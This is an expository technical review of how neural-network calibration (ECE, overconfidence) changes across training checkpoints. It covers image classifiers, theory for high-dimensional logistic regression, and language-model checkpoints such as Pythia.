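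The change in learning rate also makes checkpoints harder to compare. In both ResNet runs, the NLL began to overfit after a tenfold cut in the learning rate, whereas in the one-weight example such a cut would slow the growth of confidence. A plausible explanation is that large steps had kept the network from fitting its hardest training images. Smaller steps would have let it fit them, so conflicting labels no longer limited its confidence. Checkpoints from before and after the cut differ in both learning rate and training time, and neither run can separate the effects of the two.

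Calibration also starts to worsen at different epochs in different runs. In *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce*, a 34-layer ResNet trained with cross-entropy for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 reached its best validation loss and ECE early, then got worse on both. Its confidence levelled off within tens of epochs. An "early" checkpoint at epoch 100 could therefore come before overconfidence begins in one run and long after it begins in another.

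Measurements on the training images help to explain why the network's own training data give no warning. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, tracked calibration in a small fully connected network on CIFAR-10. Its training ECE was low at the start, rose, and later fell again. The fall follows from the definition of ECE. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, the accuracy in every bin is 1, so

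$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}} = 1 - \text{average confidence}$$

From then on, higher confidence always improves calibration on the training set. On held-out images, where some predictions stay wrong, the ECE did not fall consistently, and in some runs it rose as training progressed.

Morosini and colleagues trained a 20-layer ResNet with several optimisers and found that the gap between training and test calibration depended on which one they used. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, gave a training ECE of 0.000 and a test ECE of 0.081, with 75.2% of test images correct. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where small changes barely raise the loss, gave a training ECE of 0.006 and a test ECE of 0.020, with 85.0% correct. A more accurate network has less room for overconfidence, but that explains only part of the difference, since the test ECE was about a third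 of the error rate with the standard method and about an eighth with sharpness-aware minimisation.

### Newer image models

All of these runs used small images, and most used ResNets trained from scratch. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families, including several pretrained on much larger datasets. On ImageNet, the Vision Transformer, MLP-Mixer (which uses neither convolutions nor attention) and BiT (a type of ResNet) families were both more accurate and better calibrated than older networks. In one comparison between Vision Transformers, the smaller model had an error of 19.4% and an ECE of 0.010, and the larger one had an error of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017. Greater size still made calibration slightly worse, as Guo and colleagues had found, but both ECEs were far below the 0.165 of their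 CIFAR-100 network.

Most of the models remained slightly overconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. The exception was the EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family, which was strongly underconfident and was the only one trained with label smoothing. To test whether smoothing was the cause, Minderer and colleagues trained similar networks with different amounts of it and found that it lowered their confidence. So a late checkpoint need not be overconfident if the training targets give the correct class a probability below 1.

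Their experiment on training time is the most relevant to checkpoints. They pretrained BiT models for different numbers of steps, adapted the learning-rate schedule to each length, and then fine-tuned every model on ImageNet. For a 101-layer model, longer pretraining lowered the error from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised the ECE only slightly, from 0.019 to 0.028. Each model completed its own schedule, so this comparison avoids the problem of checkpoints taken before and after a cut in the learning rate.

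To weigh the worse calibration against the gain in accuracy, Minderer and colleagues considered a system that can pass uncertain cases to a person for a fixed fee, as a hospital might do with scans. The total cost combines these fees with the cost of wrong predictions. In most of the settings they tried, the longer-trained model had a lower total cost despite its higher ECE.

They found no consistent effect from the amount of pretraining data. After temperature scaling, a 50-layer BiT model had an ECE of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 when pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, respectively. They suggested that architecture matters more, because the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer remained better calibrated than the convolutional models after temperature scaling. However, temperature scaling made BiT's calibration similar to that of the ResNets in Guo and colleagues'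 study. These two groups of ResNets therefore differed largely in overall confidence, which the length of training can affect.

The underconfidence that Hekler and colleagues measured in ConvNeXt also appeared in two newer transformers, EVA and BEiT. ConvNeXt had a higher ECE than the older Vision Transformer but was more accurate, at 86.2% against 81.8%. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer, so most of ConvNeXt's calibration error was again in its overall level of confidence.

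Hekler and colleagues tested finished models, so their results do not show how confidence changed during training. They list architecture, pretraining data, data augmentation and regularisation as possible causes of the underconfidence, but did not separate their effects. When they fine-tuned ConvNeXt, BEiT and two older models on four medical image collections, the more accurate models were again better calibrated, which is some evidence against architecture as the cause. They attributed the unusual behaviour on ImageNet to how developers had trained the models, especially the extensive pretraining on similar images.

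Nakkiran and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for why only some classifiers are severely overconfident. People who train image classifiers care about the error rate and often continue while the test loss is rising, whereas people who train language models watch the test loss and stop before it rises. On this view, Guo and colleagues' network is overconfident because of when they chose to stop training. Their training curves fit this explanation, since the error was still improving when the loss was not. But this is an observation about common practice, and it does not explain why ConvNeXt is underconfident.

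### The first epochs

An untrained network usually starts with only a small gap between confidence and accuracy. With ten classes, it gives each label a probability of about 0.1 and is right about 10% of the time, so its ECE is close to zero even though its predictions are useless. It then becomes underconfident if accuracy rises faster than confidence. If confidence keeps rising throughout training, the network might later pass through another calibrated stage and end overconfident.

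Calibration can be poor early in training. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher ECE at epoch 40 than at epoch 60 or 200 for a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, but does not specify whether confidence was too high or too low at epoch 40.

*Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* reports a clear case of early underconfidence in a classifier trained by reinforcement learning rather than maximum likelihood. The classifier improves its prediction over several steps and earns a reward for each improvement. The training method limits how far predictions can move in each round, so confidence lagged behind accuracy, and the ECE rose above 0.6 before confidence caught up. The same type of network trained with cross-entropy had no such limit, and its confidence rose as quickly as the network could fit the data.

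Under cross-entropy, early underconfidence does appear when many training labels are wrong. *ProSelfLC* (2022) describes networks trained with 20% or 40% of the labels replaced at random. Their accuracy was much higher than their confidence until they began to fit the wrong labels, at around 21,000 training steps. The gap peaked at that point and was larger with 40% noise.

A network that cannot yet tell which 40% of its training labels are wrong minimises its training loss by giving the true class a probability of about 0.6. Its top prediction may still be the true class almost every time, so its accuracy against the true labels can be well above 90%. The network is underconfident because its training labels are noisier than the labels used to measure accuracy. This underconfidence is little evidence about networks trained on clean labels, where the confidence that minimises the training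 loss is higher from the start.

Low accuracy also makes the calibration of early checkpoints harder to measure. Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero on a finite test set, because the accuracy in each bin differs from its true value by chance. Minderer and colleagues used 40,000 images in 100 bins of 400. In a bin of that size, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.020 if the true accuracy is 50%, but only about 0.009 if it is 95%. These values are as large as many of the differences between their models. When they compared BiT models after temperature scaling, whether ECE rose or fell with error depended on the number of bins. An early checkpoint with a slightly higher ECE than a later one may therefore be no worse calibrated.

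## Is it overfitting or convergence? Measurements and proofs

By the end of a long run, a network has usually fitted its training labels and also come close to converging, so one set of test curves cannot separate the effects of the two. Carrell and colleagues therefore measured calibration on the training set as well as on test data. They start from a simple decomposition:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{test}} \le \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}} + \bigl|\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}}\bigr|$$

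The training ECE depends on how well the optimiser has done its work. The other term, which they call the calibration generalisation gap, measures how much calibration changes on new data. The inequality is true of any two numbers, so it has no content until someone measures the terms. Carrell and colleagues claim that for networks trained with cross-entropy, the training ECE is close to zero throughout training, even while the network still misclassifies many training images. They also claim that the ordinary generalisation gap limits the calibration gap:

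$$\bigl|\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}}\bigr| \le \bigl|\mathrm{Error}_{\text{test}} - \mathrm{Error}_{\text{train}}\bigr|$$

If both claims hold, a network with a training error of 15% and a test error of 18% has a test ECE of at most about 0.03. Carrell and colleagues state the claims informally, as patterns in their experiments, and do not expect them to hold in every setting.

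### Repeated images and fresh images

Their main experiment is the comparison of car and truck classifiers mentioned earlier. The images come from CIFAR-5m, a set of six million images generated by a model trained on CIFAR-10 and labelled by another network. One small Vision Transformer made 100 passes over the same 10,000 images, and another made a single pass over a million. Both took the same number of optimisation steps, so any difference between them must come from the data, not the length of training.

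With repeated images, the test ECE fell along with the test error until about batch 608, when the error was still high but the model was well calibrated. By batch 992 the test error had fallen further, but the test ECE was rising and most of the model's predictions had a confidence of 0.9 or more. By batch 4,032 the training error and training ECE were approaching zero, and the test ECE was close to the test error. The two models' test ECEs had diverged at around batch 500. As in Guo and colleagues' run, calibration worsened while accuracy was still improving.

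A model that has seen a million images should also be more accurate, which leaves it less room for overconfidence. Carrell and colleagues therefore compared models at similar test errors. They trained eight models to the end on fixed sets of 500 to 10,000 images, and the final test ECE rose roughly in line with the test error. They then measured the fresh-image model at points in training when its test error was similar. Its ECE stayed at or below 0.05 over a wide range of errors, so a high error rate does not by itself produce a high ECE. Ten-class versions of the experiments, with 25,000 repeated images, gave similar results.

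### Why test ECE tends towards test error

Carrell and colleagues remark that with unlimited training, the test ECE of a network that fits its training set converges to its test error. This follows from the growth of the logits. Suppose a model has a test error of e and an average confidence of c, and is overconfident in every bin. The absolute values in the ECE then make no difference, and

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{test}} = c - (1 - e) = e - (1 - c)$$

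As c approaches 1, the ECE approaches e, which is why it levelled off at 0.10 in the earlier example with 90% accuracy. In the actual run, the ECE ended slightly below the test error, which they attribute to limited training time, a learning rate still above zero, and binning.

By the same formula, their bound on the calibration gap holds almost automatically at the end of training. When the training error and training ECE are both zero, the bound only requires the test ECE to be no larger than the test error, which is true of any model that is overconfident in every bin. Earlier checkpoints, when the training error is still well above zero, provide better evidence. Carrell and colleagues measured both gaps throughout training for ResNets, Vision Transformers, MLP-Mixers, AlexNets, DenseNets and plain convolutional networks, and the calibration gap stayed below the error gap in all of them.

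The bound can be loose. Morosini and colleagues trained a 20-layer ResNet with stochastic gradient descent, and it had a test error of 24.8% and a test ECE of 0.081. For a network with that test error and no training error, the bound allows a calibration gap of almost 0.25. A large generalisation gap makes severe overconfidence possible, but the actual amount also depends on how large the logits have grown.

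One special kind of training, differentially private training, provably makes a model behave similarly on training and test data. It adds noise so that no single example can change the resulting model much. A training method is δ-stable if replacing one example changes the probability of any set of outcomes by at most δ. *What You See is What You Get* (Kulynych, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with a δ-stable method, the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 differs by at most δ between training and test data, in expectation. Confidence minus correctness runs from −1 to 1, so a model's average overconfidence differs by at most 2δ, also in expectation.

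The usual measure of privacy is a number ε, with smaller values meaning more privacy. Kulynych and colleagues show that, in the simplest case, δ is at most $(e^\varepsilon - 1)/(e^\varepsilon + 1)$. Ordinary training has no comparable guarantee. At ε = 0.1, δ is at most 0.05, so overconfidence can grow by at most 0.10 from training to test data. At ε = 1, the limit on that growth is 0.92, which rules out almost nothing.

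### Calibration on the training set

A network can misclassify many of its training images and still be well calibrated on them. Błasiok and colleagues offer an explanation based on their condition for calibration, that no simple adjustment of the network's outputs would lower the loss. A few extra layers could represent any such adjustment, and in a deep network gradient descent may find it easily. Learning to tell the images apart is much harder, so calibration can be nearly right long before the error is low.

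They also prove a quantitative version for two labels, which *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) applies to a finite training set. Let G be the most that the training NLL can fall if someone adds to each logit a correction that depends smoothly on that logit. The measure of calibration is the smooth calibration error, S. To find it, take the label (0 or 1) minus the predicted probability on each example, multiply by a slowly varying function of the logit with values between −1 and 1, and average. S is the largest average that any such function can produce. The two quantities satisfy

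$$2S^2 \le G \le 4S$$

If no such correction can lower the training NLL by more than 0.0002, S is at most 0.01. The paper derives such a bound for models trained with a penalty on large weights, then bounds how much larger S can be on new data. Its proof has the same two parts as the decomposition by Carrell and colleagues.

The argument requires that the optimiser has already made the easy improvements. This condition can fail partway through training, as the temporary rise in training ECE in Morosini and colleagues' small fully connected network suggests. Training ECE closely followed the sharpness of the loss, which measures how steeply the loss curves around the current weights. With stochastic gradient descent, their correlation over training was 0.84. Both peaked at about the same time, when the steps had become almost too large for the curvature and training was close to unstable.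 The claim that training ECE stays near zero throughout is therefore too strong, and some miscalibration in the middle of a run may reflect too little convergence.

For the later stage, when the network classifies every training image correctly, Morosini and colleagues prove bounds on the training ECE in terms of the logits. Let the margin $m_i$ be the correct label's logit minus the largest of the other logits. If every training margin is positive, then

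$$\frac{1}{K}\,Q \;\le\; \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}} \;\le\; (K-1)\,Q, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-m_i}$$

With two labels and a margin of 4.4 on every image, Q is 0.012 and the ECE must lie between 0.006 and 0.012. For test data, the paper gives only an upper bound of this type, and misclassified images have negative margins. A single test image with a margin of −5 adds 148 to the sum, which in a test set of 100 images pushes Q above 1 and makes the bound useless. Muon, an optimiser that evens out the sizes of the gradient's components, gave unusually large training margins. With it, training ECE fell almost to zero while test ECE stayed high.

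Yoon, Tee and colleagues (2023), in *ESD*, show the same divergence in an example of ordinary NLL training. The training ECE approached zero while the test ECE rose, and the model also overfit in accuracy. They conclude that penalizing calibration error on the same training data would achieve little, because the error there is already close to zero. In their experiments, they set aside 10% of the training set for such a penalty.

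### More dimensions than samples

These measurements link overconfidence to the difference between training and test data, but they do not prove what the optimiser must do. Wu and colleagues supply proofs for logistic regression, the linear classifier for two labels. They assume that each input x is a vector of Gaussian features with covariance matrix Σ, and that the labels, written as ±1, really do follow a logistic model with true weights $w^*$:

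$$P(y = 1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x^\top w^*}}$$

The true weights therefore minimise the expected loss, and any miscalibration comes from the sample or the training method. The labels are noisy, because most inputs have a true probability well away from 0 and 1. But there are at least as many dimensions as samples, so some weight vector fits every training label, including the improbable ones. As a result, the norm of the weights grows without limit during training.

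In a simulation with 2,000 dimensions and 1,000 samples, Wu and colleagues set the first 100 true weights to 1 and the rest to 0, and gave the i-th feature a variance of $i^{-2}$. The true logits have a variance of about 1.63. A classifier using the true weights would misclassify about 29% of new examples, and its average loss would be about 0.56. Under gradient descent, the expected loss and the error rate on new data came close to these values at a suitable stopping time, but both grew as the weights began to fit every training label.

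The image networks' accuracy kept improving, but in the simulation an early checkpoint was better at both classifying and estimating probabilities.

### What the theorems establish

The first theorem of Wu and colleagues concerns an early checkpoint. Let $w^*_{0:k}$ keep only the k directions that contribute most to the true logits, and let $w^*_{k:\infty}$ be the remainder. Gradient descent starts from zero and stops at the first step t where its training loss is no higher than that of $w^*_{0:k}$. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, the excess expected loss is then at most a constant times

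$$\sqrt{\frac{\max\{1,\ \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\,\lVert w^*_{0:k}\rVert^2\}\,\ln^2(n/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; \lVert w^*_{k:\infty}\rVert_{\Sigma}^2$$

The square root accounts for the error in learning k directions from n samples. The other term is the variance of the part of the true logits that comes from the neglected directions. If k grows slowly enough as n increases, both terms shrink to zero, so the checkpoint's expected loss approaches the lowest possible value.

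The proof depends on how far gradient descent can travel. For a suitably small step size η, any comparison vector u and the weights $w_t$ after t steps satisfy

$$\frac{\lVert w_t - u\rVert^2}{2\eta t} + \hat{L}(w_t) \;\le\; \hat{L}(u) + \frac{\lVert u\rVert^2}{2\eta t}$$

where $\hat{L}$ is the training loss. One step before stopping, the training loss is still at least as high as that of u. The inequality then implies that the distance from the weights to u is at most the length of u, so the weights are at most twice as long as u. Standard results for linear models with weights of limited length show that the training loss is close to the expected loss on new data.

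A low excess loss also guarantees accurate probabilities. Wu and colleagues define calibration error as the average squared difference between the predicted and true probability for each input, and show that it is at most half the excess loss. An excess loss of 0.02 therefore limits the root-mean-square error in the probabilities to 0.1. This definition is stricter than ECE. The forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day has an ECE of zero, but has a nonzero error by this measure if the true chance varies from day to day.

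If training never stops, however, the weights keep growing in a fixed direction, the expected loss rises without limit, and the calibration error stays above a positive constant. An input with a true probability of 0.7 ends up with a prediction near 0 or 1. The model is also poorly calibrated by the usual measure, because its ECE approaches its error rate, which cannot be below 29% in the simulated problem.

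Wu and colleagues also study problems in which only a few directions matter and the number of dimensions is somewhat larger than the number of samples, n. They prove that, with high probability, any weights that fit every training label have an excess error rate of at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$. Halving this lower bound requires raising n to its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. An early-stopped model needs far fewer samples to reach a small excess error.

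### The stopping time uses the answer

These theorems guarantee that a good checkpoint exists on the way to convergence, but they do not give a practical way to find it. The stopping rule compares the training loss with that of the true weights, or of their most important part, which are unknown in a real problem. In the simulated problem, a version of the rule that uses all the true weights would stop when the training loss has fallen to roughly 0.56. Someone who saw only the 1,000 samples could not work out that number from the training loss, which keeps falling towards zero. Wu and colleagues call the rule "not a practical algorithm" and present the result as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time.

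If the labels do not follow a logistic model, a version of the bound on the loss still holds, but it no longer limits the error in the probabilities. The theorems cover only linear classifiers. For deep networks, the evidence that an early checkpoint is better calibrated remains experimental.

### Overconfidence without fitting every label

Work on logistic regression with more samples than dimensions shows that a model can be overconfident even when it cannot fit all its training labels, although Wu and colleagues' result might suggest otherwise. In this setting, if the labels are noisy enough, no weights fit them all, the training loss has a minimum at finite weights, and gradient descent converges to it.

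Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 samples with 800 features, or five samples per feature. Textbooks often treat five or ten samples per feature as enough for the estimated coefficients to be right on average. The data followed a logistic model, and the true probabilities mostly lay between 0.011 and 0.989. Yet the fitted coefficients were centred on about 1.5 times the true ones. Their theory, which lets the numbers of samples and features grow in a fixed ratio, predicts a factor of 1.499 for this case. With ten samples per feature, it predicts 1.168, and simulations with 8,000 samples gave 1.1681.

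The inflation factor approaches 1 as the number of samples per feature grows, so the classical theory is correct in the limit for which it was derived. Sur and Candès found the same factor with non-Gaussian features that took the values 0, 1 and 2, as genetic markers do.

Inflated coefficients push predictions towards 0 and 1. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, worked out what this does to calibration. Among inputs that receive a prediction of p, let $\Delta_p$ be p minus the average true probability, so that a positive value above p = 0.5 means overconfidence. With Gaussian features of equal variance,

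$$\Delta_p = p - \mathbb{E}_Z\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert w^*\rVert}{\lVert \hat{w}\rVert}\cos\theta\;\sigma^{-1}(p) \;+\; \lVert w^*\rVert\sin\theta\; Z\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, $\hat{w}$ is the vector of fitted weights, θ is the angle between $\hat{w}$ and the true weights, and Z is a standard normal variable. A prediction determines the part of the input that lies along $\hat{w}$. The true logit also depends on a part perpendicular to $\hat{w}$, which produces the random term because the prediction gives no information about it.

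The formula converts Sur and Candès's figures into probabilities. With five samples per feature, the fitted weight vector is about 1.77 times as long as the true one and points about 32 degrees away from it, so predictions of 90% come true only about 70% of the time. With ten samples per feature, they come true about 81% of the time.

Shrinking the fitted vector in the first case to the true length would still leave predictions of 90% coming true only about 81% of the time, because the vector's direction is wrong. Calibration requires dividing the logits by about 2.6, which leaves the vector roughly a third shorter than the true one.

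### How general the effect is

Bai and colleagues proved that logistic regression is overconfident at every confidence level between 0.5 and 1 when the ratio of dimensions d to samples n is fixed and small. The error is roughly proportional to d/n. In the classical analysis, by contrast, d stays fixed while n grows, and the model is about equally likely to be overconfident or underconfident at a given level. In simulations with 100 dimensions, they found overconfidence at every ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 0.25, and it increased with the ratio.

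They also fitted a linear classifier to 25,000 real images from five classes of CIFAR-10. It was overconfident, possibly because real images do not follow a linear model. To test this, they drew new labels at random from the fitted model's probabilities and trained again. The linear model was now correct by construction, but the overconfidence was greater than before.

Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident depends on the function that turns logits into probabilities. Bai and colleagues proved that any function that flattens out steadily above zero, as the logistic function does, leads to overconfidence when there are enough samples per dimension. They also constructed a function that curves the other way near zero and causes underconfidence, but only for predictions between about 0.50 and 0.51. In their theory, overconfidence is therefore the usual result of fitting a correct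 model to limited data.

In *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022), Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues tracked the gap between a prediction of 0.75 and the average true probability as the number of samples per dimension increased. In their noisy example, the training data were separable up to about 2.4 samples per dimension. Below that point, the weights grow without limit, so only inputs almost exactly on the boundary receive a prediction of 0.75. Their true probability averages 0.5, so the error is 0.25. Above that point, the training loss has a minimum, and with enough data the error fell to about 0.0011. It did not reach zero because the labels followed a curve slightly different from the logistic one.

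A model can be overconfident even when its accuracy is close to optimal. In another example from Clarté and colleagues, with ten samples per dimension, logistic regression was overconfident even though its test error was 17.4%, against 17.3% for the best possible method on the same data. That method averages the predictions of all weight vectors in proportion to their probability given the data, and they prove that it is perfectly calibrated. Overconfidence is therefore avoidable even with limited data. It arises because maximum likelihood selects a single weight vector and treats it as certain.

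A penalty on large weights makes up for some of this. As Clarté and colleagues strengthened it, overconfidence shrank and then turned into underconfidence. The strength that minimised the validation loss usually left less overconfidence than the strength that minimised the error rate, although the order reversed with many samples and much noise. (*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) uses a similar model to follow the calibration and refinement parts of the loss separately as the penalty changes.)

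Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, prove that a correction based on the angle θ restores calibration as samples and dimensions grow together. The correction mixes the fitted logit with random noise, using more noise when the fitted direction is worse. The angle can be estimated from the training data if the features' covariance is known. They also show that Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an offset to the logits on held-out data, converges to the same correction when the true probabilities follow a normal curve, which is close to the logistic one. Temperature scaling is the same method without the offset. This helps explain why adjusting one or two numbers can calibrate a model with thousands of weights, since the adjustment only has to lower the model's confidence to allow for the error in its direction, not correct that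 error.

### Which of them is the cause

The cases differ in whether training has converged and in whether the model fits every label:

| Setting | Converged? | Fits every training label? | Calibration on new data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vision Transformer, 10,000 images repeated 100 times | Nearly | Nearly | ECE close to the test error |
| Vision Transformer, a million images seen once | After equally many steps | No repeated labels to fit | ECE at or below 0.05 |
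| Logistic regression, 2,000 dimensions and 1,000 samples, unlimited training | In direction only | Yes | ECE tends to the error rate |
| The same, with the best stopping time | No | No | Loss near the lowest possible |
| Logistic regression, five samples per dimension | Yes | No | Predictions of 90% come true about 70% of the time |
| Logistic regression, very many samples per dimension | Yes | No | Nearly perfect if the model is correct |

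Whether convergence causes overconfidence depends on how closely the minimum of the training loss resembles that of the expected loss. On separable data with noisy labels, approaching the minimum of the training loss makes the model badly overconfident, and stopping early prevents this. The last two rows both describe fully converged models, yet only one is badly overconfident. More optimisation does no harm when the two minima are close, as they are for models trained on fresh images and, on a much larger scale, for language models trained on most of their text only once.

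Fitting every training label, which is one meaning of overfitting, is enough to cause overconfidence when the labels are noisy and training continues. It isn't necessary, because Sur and Candès's model was overconfident even though it could not fit all its labels. A broader definition of overfitting, as adapting to chance patterns in one sample so that the training loss understates the loss on new data, covers both cases. At the minimum in Sur and Candès's setting, no rescaling of the weights would lower the training loss, so temperature scaling on the training data would return a temperature of exactly 1. On new data the best temperature is about 2.6, so the model has a calibration generalisation gap.

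This milder form is more precisely called finite-sample bias. Its size is roughly proportional to d/n and it disappears as data accumulate, whereas on separable data the logits grow without limit. Nobody has a comparable formula for how much of a deep network's overconfidence comes from each. In a network that has fitted all its labels and trained for a long time, the unlimited growth probably matters more.

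An earlier checkpoint could help in either case. Gradient descent usually starts from small weights, so on its way to a minimum with inflated weights it probably passes through better-calibrated ones, similar to those a moderate weight penalty would produce. A less overconfident earlier checkpoint therefore doesn't show that the final model had memorised its labels. If the error instead comes from a model that cannot represent the true probabilities, as in the logistic example of Błasiok and colleagues, the error persists at the minimum even with unlimited data, and there is no general reason to expect an earlier checkpoint to be better.

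## Language model checkpoints in pretraining and fine-tuning

Most language models go through two rounds of maximum-likelihood training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in hundreds of billions of tokens of text, most of which it sees only once. In fine-tuning, it trains on a much smaller set of examples for a particular purpose, often for several epochs. If overconfidence comes from fitting a limited sample too closely, later checkpoints should stay calibrated in pretraining and become overconfident in fine-tuning. If long optimisation were enough to cause overconfidence, it should be worse in pretraining, which usually takes far more steps.

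The comparison is only a rough natural experiment, because the two rounds also differ in learning rate, kind of labels and number of possible answers.

### How often Pythia saw its training text

*Pythia* (2023), by Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, provides the most useful public checkpoints for this question. It is a suite of 16 language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and 154 checkpoints each. Each model trained on 300 billion tokens, in 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens. Eight models trained on the Pile, an English text collection of 334 billion tokens, so they completed about 90% of one pass. The other eight trained on a copy without near-duplicate documents, which has 207 billion tokens, so they completed about one and a half passes.

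Models trained on either version of the Pile are trained on some text more than once. Removing near-duplicates shrank the Pile by 38%, so even the first pass through the original repeats a good deal of text. For the deduplicated models, the second pass takes up the last 48,000 steps, according to *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024). This pass repeats documents but not necessarily whole training sequences, because the training code joins documents end to end and cuts the result into fixed-length pieces.

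Biderman and colleagues found no evidence that the second pass lowered scores on a range of benchmarks. Those scores mostly measure accuracy, so confidence could have risen without lowering them. Still, the second pass was only half complete, which is far less repetition than the 100 passes that made Carrell and colleagues' image classifier overconfident.

### Calibration across Pythia's checkpoints

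Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, followed the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters through pretraining. They tested it at steps 256 and 512, then at each doubling from 2,000 to 128,000, and finally at 143,000. (They call 1,000 steps an epoch, but 1,000 steps cover only about 0.6% of the Pile.)

The first test used 100,000 held-out samples from the Pile and checked whether the model's predicted token matched the real one at a random position in each. Accuracy and calibration both improved very early in training. After that, accuracy kept rising while the ECE stayed low. Confidence must therefore have risen about as fast as accuracy, unlike in Guo and colleagues' image classifier, whose test loss rose as its accuracy improved. Using a checkpoint from the middle of this run would have lowered accuracy without noticeably improving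 calibration.

The second test asked the model to predict the first token of a name or other entity in Wikipedia text. At steps 256 and 512, the model was almost never right, however confident it was. Its calibration improved much more over training on this task than on ordinary text.

The third test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The model's accuracy stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its ECE fell through most of training but rose at step 143,000. Zhu and colleagues thought this rise might be a sign of overfitting, but they offered that only as a hypothesis because Pythia has no later checkpoints.

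Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, given the number of passes over the data. If the model trained on the original Pile, it never finished its first pass. If it trained on the deduplicated copy, the second pass began around step 96,000, yet the ECE had not risen by step 128,000. A simpler possibility is that the model had a slightly stronger bias toward one answer letter at one checkpoint. When accuracy is stuck near 25%, the ECE of an overconfident model is roughly its average confidence minus 0.25, so a stronger bias would raise it. Pythia includes a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps between 128,000 and 143,000, so it would be easy to check whether the rise was a trend or a fluctuation.

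### When lower entropy is justified

A model that learns to predict text better should produce lower-entropy outputs. When its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, its average NLL equals its average entropy, so both fall as it improves. In an overconfident model, the entropy is typically lower than the NLL.

A model that chooses between two labels with a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time has an entropy and NLL of 0.67. If further training raises both confidence and accuracy to 0.8, entropy and NLL both fall to 0.50, and the extra confidence is justified. If only the confidence rises to 0.8, the entropy still falls to 0.50, but the NLL rises to 0.78. Because the entropy is the same in both cases, low-entropy outputs late in training are weak evidence of overfitting unless accuracy or held-out loss has stopped improving.

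Durai (2025), in *Phases of Uncertainty*, tracked entropy and ECE together in a small experiment. He trained GPT-2, an early language model, for 3,000 steps on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and repeated the run with five random seeds. He measured confidence as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output and a uniform distribution over its V possible tokens, which is log V minus the entropy. He then divided training into three phases:

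| Phase | Steps | Average entropy | ECE on Wikipedia text | ECE on news text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early learning | 50–1,500 | 1.354 | 0.005 | 0.033 |
| Rising confidence | 1,550–2,900 | 1.302 | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| Plateau | 2,950–3,000 | 1.296 | 0.006 | 0.040 |

Durai calls the middle phase a "danger zone" and advises against deploying checkpoints from it. ECE rose with all five seeds, but on Wikipedia text the increase was only about 0.001, which would hardly matter to anyone using the probabilities. He reports that the loss was still improving, so an earlier checkpoint would have predicted the text less well.

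The phases may reflect the method more than the model. The first phase ends where a search of the first half of training finds the highest confidence. The reported boundary, step 1,500, is exactly the midpoint of training, which is what the search would return if confidence kept rising. The plateau consists of only two checkpoints. The data support only the conclusion that the ECE was slightly higher in the second half of training than in the first.

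WikiText-2 has only about two million words, so 3,000 steps probably covered it several times. In that respect, the experiment is more like fine-tuning than Pythia's pretraining. The increase was larger on news articles from outside the training data, which also fits the pattern in fine-tuned models.

### From tokens to whole answers

A model can be calibrated on the next token without having a useful confidence in its answer to a question. It assigns separate probabilities to "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", although all three give the same answer. In the work on concept-level calibration mentioned earlier, Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy. For example, among questions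 where the largest group has 70% of the responses, that group's answer should be right 70% of the time.

Pretraining does not directly train models to be calibrated in this way. Their explanation extends the condition from Błasiok and colleagues, that a predictor is calibrated when no simple adjustment of its outputs would lower its expected loss. Suppose a model has a confidence of 70% on some set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every response in the largest group by 6/7 and that of every other response by 4/3 would lower its average loss by 0.023. The loss would rise by 0.154 on the 60% of questions where the largest group is right and fall by 0.288 on the other 40%.

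More generally, let z be a response to the question x, and let c be the share of the largest group. The adjusted model is

$$p'(z \mid x) \;\propto\; p(z \mid x)\, e^{\tau(c)} \ \text{ if } z \text{ is in the largest group}, \qquad p'(z \mid x) \;\propto\; p(z \mid x) \ \text{ otherwise}$$

where τ can be any function of c with values between −1 and 1. In the example, τ(0.7) is about −0.44. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly semantically calibrated exactly when no such τ lowers its expected loss.

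A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it has to change the probability of the first token before it has generated the rest of the answer. It can do so easily only if it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. The researchers proved that, if it can, the adjustment is a simple function of quantities the model can already compute. They assume, with only partial theoretical support, that pretraining finds this adjustment.

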